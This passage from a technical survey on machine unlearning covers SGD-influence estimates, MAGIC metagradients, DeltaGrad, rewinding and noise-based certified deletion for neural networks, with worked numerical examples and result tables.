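where Hₜ is the Hessian of batch t at the weights the original run had at step t. If the learning rate changes, each factor uses the rate of its own step.

The formula is exact for a quadratic loss, because the gradients at two points then differ by H times the gap. In the earlier one-weight example, with training examples of value 10 and 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, removing the first example changed the final weight from 1.1 to 0.2. The formula starts with ηg\* = −1 and multiplies it by 0.9 for the one remaining step, which gives the true difference of −0.9. Single-gradient unlearning was off by 0.1 because it leaves out the factor of 0.9.

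If x\* is used in several epochs, Hara and colleagues add one such term for each use. The sum is then no longer exact, even for a quadratic loss. After a second epoch on the same two examples, the final weight is 1.991 with the first example and 0.38 without it, a difference of −1.611. The two terms of the estimate are −0.729 and −0.801, or −1.53 in total. The estimate is 5% too small because it applies the Hessian of the full batch to the gap at the second use of x\*, although the run without x\* skips that example. In a larger batch, x\* contributes only 1/b of the Hessian, so this error is usually much smaller.

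### One backward pass scores every example

A program can compute a Hessian times a vector without storing the Hessian, by taking the inner product of the vector with the gradient and differentiating the result. So it could start with the gap (η/b)g\* and update it at each step until the end of training. This would give the whole gap vector, and so an estimate of the weight distance. But for a single example this takes at least as much computation as the second run.

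Hara and colleagues save computation by asking for less. They choose a vector u and estimate only the inner product of u with w′ − w. If u is the gradient of the validation loss at the final weights, for example, the inner product approximates how much that loss would change without x\*. Hessians are symmetric, so the program can apply the factors to u instead of the gap, starting from the last step:

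u ← u − ηHₜu

Before each of these updates, it takes the inner product of u with the gradient of each example in batch t, multiplies the product by η/b, and adds the result to that example's score. One backward pass scores all the training examples.

The two-step example has only one weight, so u can start at 1. The second training example has a gradient of −1 at the weight where training used it, so its score is 0.1 × −1 = −0.1. The update then changes u to 0.9, and the first training example scores 0.9 × 0.1 × −10 = −0.9. Each score matches the effect of retraining without that example.

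The backward pass needs the weights at every step. *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (Suzuki, Kobayashi and Narihira, 2021) uses a small image classifier whose checkpoint takes up 1.236 MB, so storing one for each step of 20 epochs on MNIST would take 38.64 GB. Hara and colleagues also tried running the backward pass through only the last epoch, which reduces the storage to 1.932 GB. Suzuki and colleagues keep only the final checkpoint and use it for every step of the last epoch.

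Both shortcuts found harmful examples about as well as the methods they replaced. But they ignore what the network learned from an example in earlier epochs, so they aren't necessarily good estimates of weight distance.

### How the classical influence function differs

Statisticians were estimating the effect of removing an observation long before deep learning. Their influence function ignores the training path and compares two minima of the loss. At the minimum of the average loss over n examples, the gradients of the examples add up to zero. Removing x\* upsets this balance, and the minimum moves by about

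(1/n) H⁻¹ g\*

where H is the Hessian of the average loss at the original minimum. Suppose each of 100 examples has the loss ½(w − c)², so the minimum is the average of their values c. If the average is 2 and x\* has the value 10, the formula gives a shift of −0.08. The true shift is −0.0808.

As *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) explains, this derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training finds it. SGD-influence needs neither assumption, but it agrees with the classical formula when both assumptions hold. Suppose full-batch gradient descent has settled at a minimum with curvature 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Leaving out x\* adds 0.1 × g\*/n to the gap at every step, and each later step multiplies the earlier contributions by 0.9. The gap approaches 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) × g\*/n = g\*/n, which matches the classical formula. If the curvature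 is −1, the earlier contributions grow at every step and the gap increases without limit, but the classical formula gives −g\*/n, which is finite and has the wrong sign.

The loss of a deep network often has directions of negative curvature where training stops, so users of the classical formula add a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it positive definite. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) finds that the formula doesn't accurately predict the effect of retraining a network, but does approximate the result of a different procedure well. That procedure starts from the trained network and changes its fit to x\* while keeping its weights and its other outputs close to the original.

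Critics and defenders also disagree about how to test the classical formula. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) calls its estimates fragile, but *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) replies that this is unclear because robust tests are hard to find in difficult settings.

### Two bounds on the error

Hara and colleagues prove two theorems about the error of their estimate, both for an example that comes up once. The first covers strongly convex losses, whose curvature lies between some λ > 0 and β in every direction, with learning rates of at most 1/β. Let h(a) be the length of the initial gap (η/b)g\*, multiplied by 1 − ηa for every later step. The error is then at most

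√(2(h(λ)² + h(β)²))

This guarantee is weak because the bound on the error is always larger than the true distance. This follows from the first step of the proof, which shows that the true distance and the length of the estimate both lie between h(β) and h(λ). An estimate of zero would have a better guarantee, since its error would be the true distance, which is at most h(λ). With an initial gap of 1, η = 0.1, λ = 1, β = 2 and ten later steps, the true distance is between 0.107 and 0.349, while the bound on the error is 0.516.

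The intermediate result is more useful for estimating distance because it gives both a lower and an upper limit, while the bounds of Hardt and colleagues give only an upper one.

The second theorem covers non-convex losses. The estimate uses the Hessian at the weights of the original run, but the Hessian may be different at the weights of the other run. If it changes by at most M per unit of distance (a Lipschitz Hessian), each step adds an error of at most ηM times the squared gap, and later steps can amplify that error by up to 1 + ηβ each. With gradients no longer than L and a constant learning rate of about c/√T, the total error is at most

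e^(O(cβ√T)) · c²TL²M/β

The O means that the exponent is cβ√T up to a constant factor. If that factor and cβ are both 1, the exponential is about 22,000 for 100 steps and about 10⁴³ for 10,000 steps. It would grow faster if the learning rate weren't smaller for longer planned runs.

The bound is far too large to guarantee anything about a real run, but its derivation shows when the estimate should work. For a quadratic loss, the error is zero because M is zero. For other losses, the error added at each step depends on the square of the gap, so the relative error is smaller for a small disturbance than for a large one. No finite M exists for ReLU networks, so the theorem doesn't cover the networks that Hara and colleagues tested.

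### Tests on 200 training examples

Hara and colleagues used small training sets so that they could retrain the models without each example in turn and compare the results with their estimates. They drew 200 examples from each of three datasets: Adult (census records), 20Newsgroups (messages about PC or Mac hardware) and MNIST (only ones and sevens). On each sample they trained a logistic regression, which has a convex loss, and a network with two hidden layers of eight neurons. They set u to the gradient of the average loss on 200 validation examples.

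Kendall's tau measures how well the estimates rank the 200 examples, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the 20 examples with the largest true effects (ten in each direction) and the 20 that the method identifies. It is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The table shows averages over 100 random draws and includes the classical influence function for comparison.

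| Data and model | Tau: SGD-influence | Tau: classical | Jaccard: SGD-influence | Jaccard: classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20Newsgroups, logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Adult, network | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 20Newsgroups, network | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
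| MNIST, network | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence did better in every case. It was close to perfect for logistic regression but much less accurate for the networks. A tau of 0.45 means that about 72% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. A Jaccard index of 0.25 means that the method found about 8 of the 20 most important examples.

These networks trained for only 100 steps, while the logistic regressions trained for 200 to 800, so the shape of the loss seems to matter more than the length of the run. This is expected if convex training shrinks gaps and keeps them in the linear range.

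These results are not directly comparable with the correlations for unlearning error, because Thudi and colleagues compared different training set-ups, whereas Hara and colleagues ranked examples within one run. Hara and colleagues also measured the gap only along the direction u, so their scores don't show how well the method estimates the gap's full length.

### The estimate is a derivative

The product of I − ηH factors has another meaning. Instead of removing x\* completely, suppose we multiply its loss by 1 − ε. With ε = 0 the run is unchanged, and with ε = 1 the example is gone. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) writes the SGD step in this form:

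wₜ₊₁(ε) = wₜ(ε) − (η/b) · (sum of the other gradients + (1 − ε) g\*)

Let dₜ be the derivative of wₜ with respect to ε, taken at ε = 0. Differentiating both sides gives

dₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) dₜ + (η/b) g\*

if batch t contains x\*, and the same equation without the last term if it doesn't. The initial weights don't depend on ε, so d₀ = 0. Applying the rule step by step produces the sum that Hara and colleagues derived, with one term for each use of x\*.

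SGD-influence therefore follows the tangent line from ε = 0 to ε = 1. In the example with two epochs, the final weight is

1.991 − 1.53ε − 0.081ε²

The estimate is the linear coefficient, −1.53, and its error is the quadratic coefficient, −0.081. The derivative exists whether or not training has reached a minimum, so researchers can use this approach, called unrolled differentiation, on networks whose training stopped early.

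### MAGIC: an exact derivative for one output

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes this derivative for much larger networks. It gives each training example an importance, which is 1 if the example counts as usual and 0 if it is absent. It differentiates one output of the trained network, such as the loss on a particular test image, with respect to all the importances at once. A derivative taken through the whole of training is called a metagradient. To predict the output after removing a set of examples, the method subtracts the derivatives for those examples from the original output.

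For plain SGD, the backward pass of Hara and colleagues already computes this derivative if u is the gradient of the chosen output. MAGIC extends this method to momentum and Adam by differentiating through the optimizer's state as well as the weights. It also uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which stores only a few checkpoints and repeats parts of the training to recreate the others. For T steps, this takes on the order of T log T extra training steps and log T stored states. In practice, computing the derivative for one output takes three to five times as much computation as training. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, that came to 15 minutes on one GPU.

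REPLAY has to recreate the same weights that the original run passed through, so floating-point noise matters as it does for a verifier. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial weights, the batch order and all other randomness, both when they compute the derivative and when they retrain networks to compare with it. They call this single-model attribution because it concerns what one network would have become with different data. Retraining with a new seed would add variation that no method could predict from the data alone.

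They tested MAGIC on three set-ups:

- ResNet-9, trained from scratch on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 12 epochs, with the losses on 50 test images as outputs;
- GPT-2 with 125 million weights, fine-tuned for four epochs on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia, with the losses on 50 test passages;
- Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA on about 300,000 instructions and answers, with the losses on 32 exam questions.

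In each case they removed random sets of training examples, retrained, and computed the Spearman correlation (the Pearson correlation of the ranks) between the predicted and true losses. With 1% of the data removed, the average correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. The best earlier methods reached 0.25 for ResNet-9 and did no better than guessing for Gemma-2B.

The predicted losses were also close to the true ones without any rescaling, so MAGIC can predict output values and not just their order. Its accuracy fell as the removed set grew towards 20% of the data. *GUILD* (2026) has since used the method in imitation learning to estimate how much each recorded demonstration helps or harms the trained system.

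### Fewer passes for many outputs

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each output, so 500 outputs take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, including Ilyas, 2026) reduces the number of passes.

Let J be the matrix whose columns are the derivatives of the final weights with respect to the importance of each example. For Chen and colleagues' ResNet-9, which has 10 million weights and 50,000 training images, J has 500 billion entries. If v is the gradient of an output at the final weights, a backward pass starting from v returns vᵀJ, the influence of every example on that output. A pass starting from a weighted sum of gradients returns the same weighted sum of the corresponding influences. Chen and colleagues choose 50 or 100 such sums and use them to reconstruct the influences on all 500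 outputs, with the help of one additional forward pass for each.

MAGE and SPELL are two proposed ways to choose the sums. MAGE is designed to give a small total error in the influences, and SPELL is designed to give a high correlation between predicted and true losses. The table shows the results for ResNet-9, averaged over ten runs. The error is relative to the size of the whole table of influences.

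| Passes | Method | Relative error | Correlation, 1% removed | Correlation, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | MAGE | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 50 | SPELL | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 100 | MAGE | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 500 | MAGIC | 0 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With a tenth of the passes, SPELL reaches a little over a third of MAGIC's correlation. MAGE has a much smaller error than SPELL but a lower correlation, because the outputs with the largest influences dominate the error. Among 1,000 test images, the quarter with the largest influences accounted for 99.2% of the sum of squares. MAGE reconstructs those almost perfectly but recovers little information about the smallest influences.

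The last row also includes a new measurement of MAGIC, a correlation of 0.91, which is lower than the original 0.96. This ResNet-9 trained for 2,000 steps instead of 600, but other settings also differed, so the length of training may not be the only reason. For a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned for 256 steps on short stories, the correlation was above 0.99 with either 1% or 5% of the data removed.

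### Why first-order prediction can work when runs can be chaotic

These results seem to conflict with the perturbation experiments. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, making the perturbation a thousand times larger hardly changed the final distance, so a linear estimate was wrong by a factor of nearly a thousand. A derivative through training relies on the same linear approximation, yet it predicted losses almost perfectly.

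Fixing the randomness is necessary for this but can't fully explain it, since Kwok and colleagues fixed it too. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, also find that influence functions lose predictive power over training even when training is deterministic. They attribute this to the growing distance between the weights of the two runs.

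The training recipe matters more. Ilyas and Engstrom require it to be metasmooth, meaning that a small change in the importances changes the derivative only slightly, so doubling a small change roughly doubles its effect. They acknowledge that many standard recipes aren't metasmooth and that no simple linear predictor can work for those, so one often has to modify the recipe first.

One such modification changes Adam's update rule. Adam divides each update by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient. If v is 10⁻¹², the derivative of 1/√v is about −5 × 10¹⁷, so a tiny change in the data can change the metagradient enormously. For Gemma-2B, Ilyas and Engstrom add 10⁻⁶ to v inside the square root, which reduces the derivative's magnitude to about 5 × 10⁸.

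They also found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training were enough to make the rest of the run smooth. This fits the finding that the sensitivity of ResNet-20 drops sharply in its first few hundred steps. But the derivative then covers only the training after those steps, so an estimate of the effect of deleting an example would leave out whatever the network learned from it earlier.

The successful tests also used short runs, and most started from pre-trained networks, which are often (though not always) less sensitive. ResNet-9 was trained for 600 or 2,000 steps, while Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 25,000. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues tested first-order estimates on two tabular datasets and on BERT, and found that the estimates could be good at first but got worse with further training.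 Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that an example's influence can even change sign during training, so a derivative computed for one stage may be misleading about another.

A linear prediction adds up the separate effects of the removed examples, which also works best when the examples are few and unrelated. Suppose a dataset contains ten near-identical copies of a picture. Removing one changes little because the other nine remain, so the predicted effect of removing all ten is also small, even though removing them all could change the network a lot. MAGIC's tests removed random examples, but a person who asks for deletion may have contributed many similar ones.

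*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) deals with such cases by adding higher-order terms. The method runs training on short polynomials in a variable z instead of ordinary numbers, and reduces each example's importance by z times a random number. The coefficients of z, z² and z³ in the final weights contain information about the first, second and third derivatives. After many such runs with different random numbers, one can predict how removing any small set of examples would change any output, which need not be chosen in advance.

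Gunn tested this on microgpt, a tiny language model trained for 1,000 steps on a list of names. Gunn removed all 18 names containing the letter x and predicted the loss on the name "max". The linear prediction was clearly off, but adding higher-order terms made it accurate. The training recipe had to be smooth here too, so Gunn replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function and used a larger constant inside Adam's square root.

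The method's guarantee assumes that the higher derivatives of the output shrink fast enough, which Gunn checked only on microgpt. The test used 500 runs, but with the constants in the proof, guaranteeing an error factor of 0.1 with a failure probability of 1% would require about 82,000. For a single deletion request, retraining would take much less compute.

### A predicted output is not a predicted distance

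MAGIC's success doesn't show that the runs stay close together. In the earlier loss with two valleys, at −1 and 1, runs that start on either side of the hilltop end 2 apart, although the linear formula predicts a distance of almost zero. But if the output of interest is w², it equals 1 in both valleys, so the linear prediction that it won't change is correct.

Gunn makes the same point about training in general. An unstable calculation during training may cancel out in a particular output, which is then predictable even though the weights are not. Gunn's method therefore applies the output function directly to the polynomials instead of first predicting the new weights.

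Even if the linear approximation holds for the weights, the change in one output gives little information about the distance between the two networks. That change is approximately the inner product of the output's gradient v and the gap, meaning the difference between the networks' weights. If the output changes by 0.1 and v has length 2, the gap must be at least 0.05 long, but it could be much longer. Two random directions in ResNet-20's weight space have a cosine of about 0.002. If the gap were no better aligned with v than that, it would be about 25 long, 500 times the minimum.

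In principle, backward passes can estimate the distance if they start from random vectors instead of the gradient of an output. If the entries of the starting vector u are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the squared inner product of u with the gap equals, on average, the squared distance. Averaging over 50 such vectors would give the length of the linear estimate to within about 10%, for every training example at once. Each pass takes three to five times the computation of training, so 50 passes would take the computation of 150 to 250 training runs. This is far less than retraining 50,000 times, but far more than the one retraining needed for a single request.

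The result would still be the length of a tangent vector, which equals the true distance only while the gap stays in the linear range. Finding out how often that holds in real networks would require comparing such estimates with measured weight distances. Chen and colleagues retrained hundreds of networks with part of the data removed. Pairs like these would suit this comparison, but the researchers report only how well they predicted the losses.

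## Guaranteed deletion: turning a distance bound into added noise

To guarantee without retraining that deleted data have left no detectable trace, a network's owner needs an upper bound on the distance between its weights and those of the retrained network. The owner can then add enough random noise to the weights to hide any gap up to that size. An estimate of the distance isn't enough, because it can be accurate on average and still be too low for a particular network. A surrogate that correlates perfectly with the distance but is ten times too small would lead to ten times too little noise.

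### Hiding a gap in noise

Certified unlearning means deletion with a proof of (ε, δ)-unlearning, the privacy-style guarantee defined earlier. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, any outcome's probabilities under the unlearned and retrained networks differ by a factor of at most about 1.65, apart from the allowance δ.

The usual method comes from differential privacy, which limits what a published result can reveal about any one person's data. The owner adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight. If the distance before the noise is never more than Δ, and ε is at most 1, a standard deviation of

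σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

is enough. For Δ = 0.01 and the values above, the square root is 4.84 and σ is about 0.097.

The noisy weights can be pictured as two round clouds of the same size, with centres 0.01 apart. An observer guessing which cloud a sample came from can use only its position along the line between the centres, because the clouds are identical in every other direction. One cloud becomes 65% denser than the other only about 4.8 standard deviations out along that line, and fewer than one sample in a million lands that far out. Even an observer who knows both centres would guess right only 52% of the time. With a tenth of the noise, they would be right 70% of the time.

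The retrained network in this comparison also gets noise, so in *Descend or Rewind?* the owner adds noise once after the original training and again after every deletion. Thudi and colleagues relied on floating-point noise for their density argument and had to make assumptions about its distribution. The proof in *Descend or Rewind?* doesn't need those assumptions because the owner chooses the distribution.

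### The noise grows with the network

The noise per weight, σ, depends only on the distance bound, ε and δ. But the owner doesn't know the direction of the gap and has to add noise in every direction, so the noise vector is about σ√d long for d weights. For a million weights, that length is 97, nearly 10,000 times the gap it hides. In ResNet-20, a distance bound of 0.014 would require noise about as long as the reference distance of 71 between two independently trained networks.

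The damage also depends on the curvature of the loss. On a quadratic loss, the noise raises the expected loss by ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If that sum is 1,000, noise with a standard deviation of 0.097 per weight adds 4.7 to the loss, while guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.3. Noise in flat directions doesn't raise the loss, so the noise doesn't necessarily ruin a large network.

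A certificate does not guarantee that the network still works. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) points out that enough noise would certify any training algorithm, so it also requires the result to be close to the minimum of the loss.

If the loss has a single minimum, the owner can use more computation instead of accepting lower accuracy. In *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) first set the amount of noise according to how far above the minimum the final loss may be. If that limit is α and the loss has smoothness β, they add noise with a total length of about √(α/(2β)), regardless of the number of weights. With α = 0.01 and β = 1, the length is about 0.07.

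Spreading this fixed length over more weights leaves less noise on each, so training has to get closer to the minimum before the noise is enough. With a million weights and ε = 0.5, it has to come within about 0.000035 of the minimum. Here ε limits a related measure, the Rényi divergence. On a strongly convex loss, each step of gradient descent removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so getting closer takes relatively few extra steps.

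The proof depends on the loss having a single minimum, which gives the original and retrained models a common target. A network with hidden neurons normally has no single minimum, because reordering the neurons gives different weights with the same loss. Allouah and colleagues show that even when there is a single minimum, deleting one sufficiently unusual example can move it so far that unlearning is slower than retraining.

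### DeltaGrad: retraining with cached gradients

Another way to reduce the noise is to move the weights closer to the retrained ones before adding it. *DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) does this by imitating the retraining run step by step. During the original training, the owner stores the weights wₜ and the gradient ∇F(wₜ) of the average loss F at every step. Storing both for ResNet-20's 78,000 steps would take about 170 GB.

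Suppose the owner wants to delete r of n examples. A retraining step at weights w′ₜ needs the average gradient of the remaining examples, which equals

(n∇F(w′ₜ) − sum of the r deleted examples' gradients) / (n − r)

The deleted examples' gradients take little computation because r is small. The expensive part is ∇F(w′ₜ), which covers the whole dataset. DeltaGrad estimates it from the stored gradient:

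∇F(w′ₜ) ≈ ∇F(wₜ) + B(w′ₜ − wₜ)

Here B approximates the Hessian. DeltaGrad computes exact gradients during a burn-in period and then once every few steps. Each exact gradient is used to measure how much the gradient changes between the original weights and the new ones. L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method, uses the two most recent of these comparisons to estimate B times a vector without storing a matrix.

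With one weight, B is the change in the gradient divided by the change in the weight. For example, we can run full-batch training on the two earlier examples, whose values are 10 and 2, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting weight of 0. After one step, the original run is at 0.6 and the run without the first example is at 0.2. The gradients of F at these weights are −5.4 and −5.8, so B = −0.4/−0.4 = 1. After the second step, the runs are at 1.14 and 0.38. The stored gradient at 1.14 is −4.86, so DeltaGrad estimates the gradient of F at 0.38 as −4.86 + 1 × (0.38 − 1.14) = −5.62. This estimate is exact because the curvature is constant.

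Wu and colleagues prove that, for full-batch gradient descent, the distance between DeltaGrad's weights and the retrained weights eventually shrinks faster than r/n as the deleted fraction gets smaller. Without any correction, the distance is of order r/n. The proof assumes that:

- the deleted fraction is small;
- the loss on every example is smooth and strongly convex;
- the gradients are bounded;
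- the Hessian changes at a limited rate as the weights move;
- the weight differences used for B point in sufficiently different directions.

Strong convexity matters most because it makes old approximation errors shrink instead of grow. For SGD, the theorem holds only with a certain probability and adds a term of order 1/b^(1/4) for batches of b examples. In most of the experiments, the deleted fraction was at most 0.01, but this term is about 0.1 even with their batches of 10,200 examples.

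The table shows what happened when they deleted 100 examples one after another from regularised logistic regressions, which satisfy the convexity assumption.

| Dataset | Distance from original to retrained weights | Distance from DeltaGrad to retrained weights | Speed-up over retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0050 | 0.00014 | 2.5× |
| Covtype (forest cover) | 0.0070 | 0.000020 | 2× |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.000025 | 0.0000017 | 1.8× |
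| RCV1 (news articles) | 0.0119 | 0.0000035 | 6.5× |

DeltaGrad brought the weights between 15 and 3,400 times closer to the retrained ones. The noise could shrink by the same factors if these distances were proven bounds, but they are measurements that required retraining. A guarantee has to use the theoretical bound, which depends on the strong convexity, the rate of change of the Hessian and other constants from the proof.

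Wu and colleagues turn that bound into a guarantee by adding Laplace noise, which allows δ to be zero. Laplace noise must be scaled to the sum of the absolute differences between the weights, which can be √d times the Euclidean distance. For a distance bound of 0.01, a million weights and ε = 0.5, the noise would have a length of about 28,000, compared with 97 for Gaussian noise.

They also tested a network with one hidden layer of 300 ReLU neurons on MNIST. Its loss is neither convex nor smooth, so they used a modified version of the method that checks whether the loss looks locally convex and computes exact gradients where it doesn't. This version ran about 1.4 times as fast as retraining and stayed fairly close to the retrained weights, but without a guarantee. The schedule limited the possible speedup because it required exact gradients in the first quarter of training and at every second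 step afterwards, which is about 62% of the full computation.

### When a bound holds only on average

Many stability bounds for SGD, including most of those that Hardt and colleagues derived, limit the expected distance, but the Gaussian formula requires a limit that the distance almost never exceeds. *Descend or Rewind?* derives such a limit from Markov's inequality. If the expected distance is at most 0.01, the probability that the actual distance exceeds 0.01/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.00001, the noise then has to hide a distance of 1,000.

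| What the owner can prove about the distance | Noise needed per weight |
|---|---|
| It never exceeds 0.01 | 0.097 |
| Its root mean square is at most 0.01 | 31 |
| Its average is at most 0.01 | 9,690 |

In the last two rows, the failure allowance also doubles to 2δ.

The paper applies this to a method called rewinding. The owner goes back to a checkpoint saved K steps before the end of training and repeats those K steps on the retained data. For m deleted examples, T training steps, a learning rate η and the constants L (gradient bound) and β (smoothness) from before, the expected distance is at most

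convex loss: 2ηLm(T − K)/n

non-convex loss: (2Lm/(βn)) · ((1 + ηβ)ᵀ − (1 + ηβ)ᴷ)

Both are zero when K = T, which is full retraining. The non-convex version comes from the same growth recursion as before, so it also grows exponentially. Computing it requires β, which is unknown for most networks.

Even the convex bound rarely helps at a small δ. With L = 1, n = 50,000, η = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, rewinding halfway to delete one example leaves an expected distance of up to 0.2. Guaranteeing deletion at the same ε and δ would then take noise of about 194,000 per weight. To reduce the noise to 0.01, the owner would have to rewind to the first step. If the data is reshuffled every epoch and each batch contains one example, the distance is at most 0.2 in every run, not just on average. The noise needed is then 1.9, which is still large but 100,000 times smaller.

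Strongly convex losses can save substantial computation because the repeated steps shrink the existing gap. The number of steps to repeat therefore levels off as the original training gets longer. However, the formula in the paper's main text divides by the strong convexity μ, while the proof in its appendix divides by 1 − √(1 − ημ), which is about ημ/2. With a learning rate η of 0.01, an owner who used the main-text formula would add about 200 times too little noise.

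The paper also compares rewinding with continuing to train from the final weights on the retained data. For a small network trained on hospital records, rewinding moved the weights towards the retrained ones, while continued training moved them away from both the original and the retrained network. For a ResNet-18 trained on faces, rewinding hardly changed the distance to the retrained network. These comparisons left out the noise, so they don't show how accurate a certified network would be.

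### Certificates for neural networks

The survey *SoK* (2026) lists several kinds of certificate for non-convex losses, including ones based on approximate Newton steps and on noisy gradient descent. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) write that most earlier certificates need the smoothness constant to set the noise. Their method imposes a limit on the distance instead of deriving one. It shortens any weight vector longer than a chosen C₀ to length C₀, so any two networks are then at most 2C₀ apart.

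Hiding a gap of 2C₀ in one go would take a huge amount of noise, so they spread the noise over T steps of fine-tuning on the retained data. At each step they clip the gradient to a length of C₁, which means that two runs can't move apart by more than 2ηC₁, whatever the loss looks like. Without weight decay, the noise variance they need per step is

σ² = (9 ln(1/δ)/(ε²T)) · (C₀ + ηC₁T)²

The owner chooses every quantity in this formula, so it requires no estimates or assumptions about the loss. The noise per step is lowest at T = C₀/(ηC₁). The total variance over all steps is then 36C₀² ln(1/δ)/ε², about 4.5 times the variance needed if all the noise were added at once. But when the noise is spread over many steps, training can repair some of the damage between additions.

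The certificate compares the unlearned network with the result of applying the same noisy procedure to a retrained network. *Descend or Rewind?* calls this a weaker guarantee than a comparison with the retrained network itself.

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, deleting a random 10% of the training data. The networks had about 4,000 weights for MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. In one CIFAR-10 run, accuracy fell to almost zero during 30 noisy steps, then recovered during ordinary fine-tuning and overtook retraining after about an epoch. The method took 10 epochs to reach 40% accuracy and 23 or 24 to reach 50%, compared with 18 and 30 for retraining. With a frozen, publicly pre-trained ResNet-18 and a small trainable network on top, the method reached 60% on CIFAR-100 in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining.

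Larger networks fare worse. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of fine-tuning didn't restore it.

They also argue that if a certificate covers all possible starting weights, the certified procedure can't produce an accurate network much faster than the best retraining. Because the certificate covers random weights too, a procedure that turns the trained network into an accurate one in T steps must do nearly as well from random weights. Otherwise an observer could tell the two results apart. The procedure is therefore also a way to train from scratch in T steps. The same reasoning applies to the savings that Koloskova and colleagues measured. With ε = 1, the chance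 of missing an accuracy target from random weights is at most about 2.7 times the chance from the trained network, plus a tiny allowance. Their noisy steps followed by fine-tuning should therefore speed up training from scratch by nearly as much.

Dolgova and Stich change the method by dividing the weight space into k blocks and adding noise to one block at a time, which makes the noise vector at each step about √k times shorter. They also replace the worst-case distance 2C₀ with a measured one. To measure it, they train ten pairs of networks, one network in each pair with the deleted data and the other without it, and use a high value from the ten distances. Both networks in a pair have the same initial weights, seeds and data order.

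With these changes, a network reached 83.4% test accuracy after they deleted one class of CIFAR-10 from it, compared with 86.1% after retraining. Unlearning took less than a minute, not counting the time to train the ten pairs, and retraining took 46 minutes.

Dolgova and Stich describe this measurement-based certificate as conditional on the distance being within the measured value. Ten pairs are weak evidence that it is. Even if all ten distances are below some limit, we can say with 95% confidence only that at most 26% of pairs exceed it. Lowering that share to 0.001% would take about 300,000 pairs. If the limit later turns out to be too low, the owner can recalculate ε for the same run without repeating the unlearning.

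### Fitting the noise to the data

Differential privacy has to protect everyone in any possible dataset, so its noise has to cover the worst case over all datasets. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) shows that unlearning needs less noise, because both networks share the same retained data. The noise only has to cover how much adding the deleted examples to that data could change the trained network.

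Noise added to a median can be a thousand times smaller if it is scaled to the actual retained data instead of the worst possible dataset. Suppose 101 retained values between 0 and 100 have a median of 50, with 49.9 and 50.1 as its neighbours. Adding one more value moves the median by at most 0.05. In the worst dataset, with 50 zeros and 51 hundreds, adding a zero moves the median from 100 to 50.

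*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) sets the noise according to the example being deleted, so an ordinary example needs less noise than an influential one. Its analysis covers deterministic training whose steps never move two sets of weights further apart, as on smooth convex losses. For noisy training, it has a full certificate only for ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights). According to the paper, the main obstacle for deep networks is controlling how far deleting an individual example can shift the weights when training is non-linear.

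### Computing every reachable set of weights

Sosnin and colleagues don't need unknown constants or sampled pairs, because their intervals, described earlier, cover every permitted run. To allow for the removal of up to n examples per batch, they first bound the gradient of every example. For each weight, dropping the n smallest values from the batch gives the highest possible average gradient, and dropping the n largest gives the lowest.

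This can assume different deletions for different weights, although a real request removes the same examples for all of them, so the intervals are wider than necessary. The bounds were still tighter for removed examples than for changed labels, changed inputs or substituted examples, because the method doesn't have to allow for data it has never seen. Computing the intervals typically adds less than twice the original training time.

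A tiny problem shows most clearly how much precision the intervals lose. Sosnin and colleagues bounded the effect of flipping one label for a classifier with 10 weights and 128 training points. The intervals took about two seconds to compute, and their widths added up to 340. An exact optimisation reduced the total to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

The diagonal of the final box is an upper bound on the distance, so the owner could in principle use it to set the noise level. The owner would have to make sure the noise level doesn't depend on the deleted data, since otherwise it could reveal something about that data.

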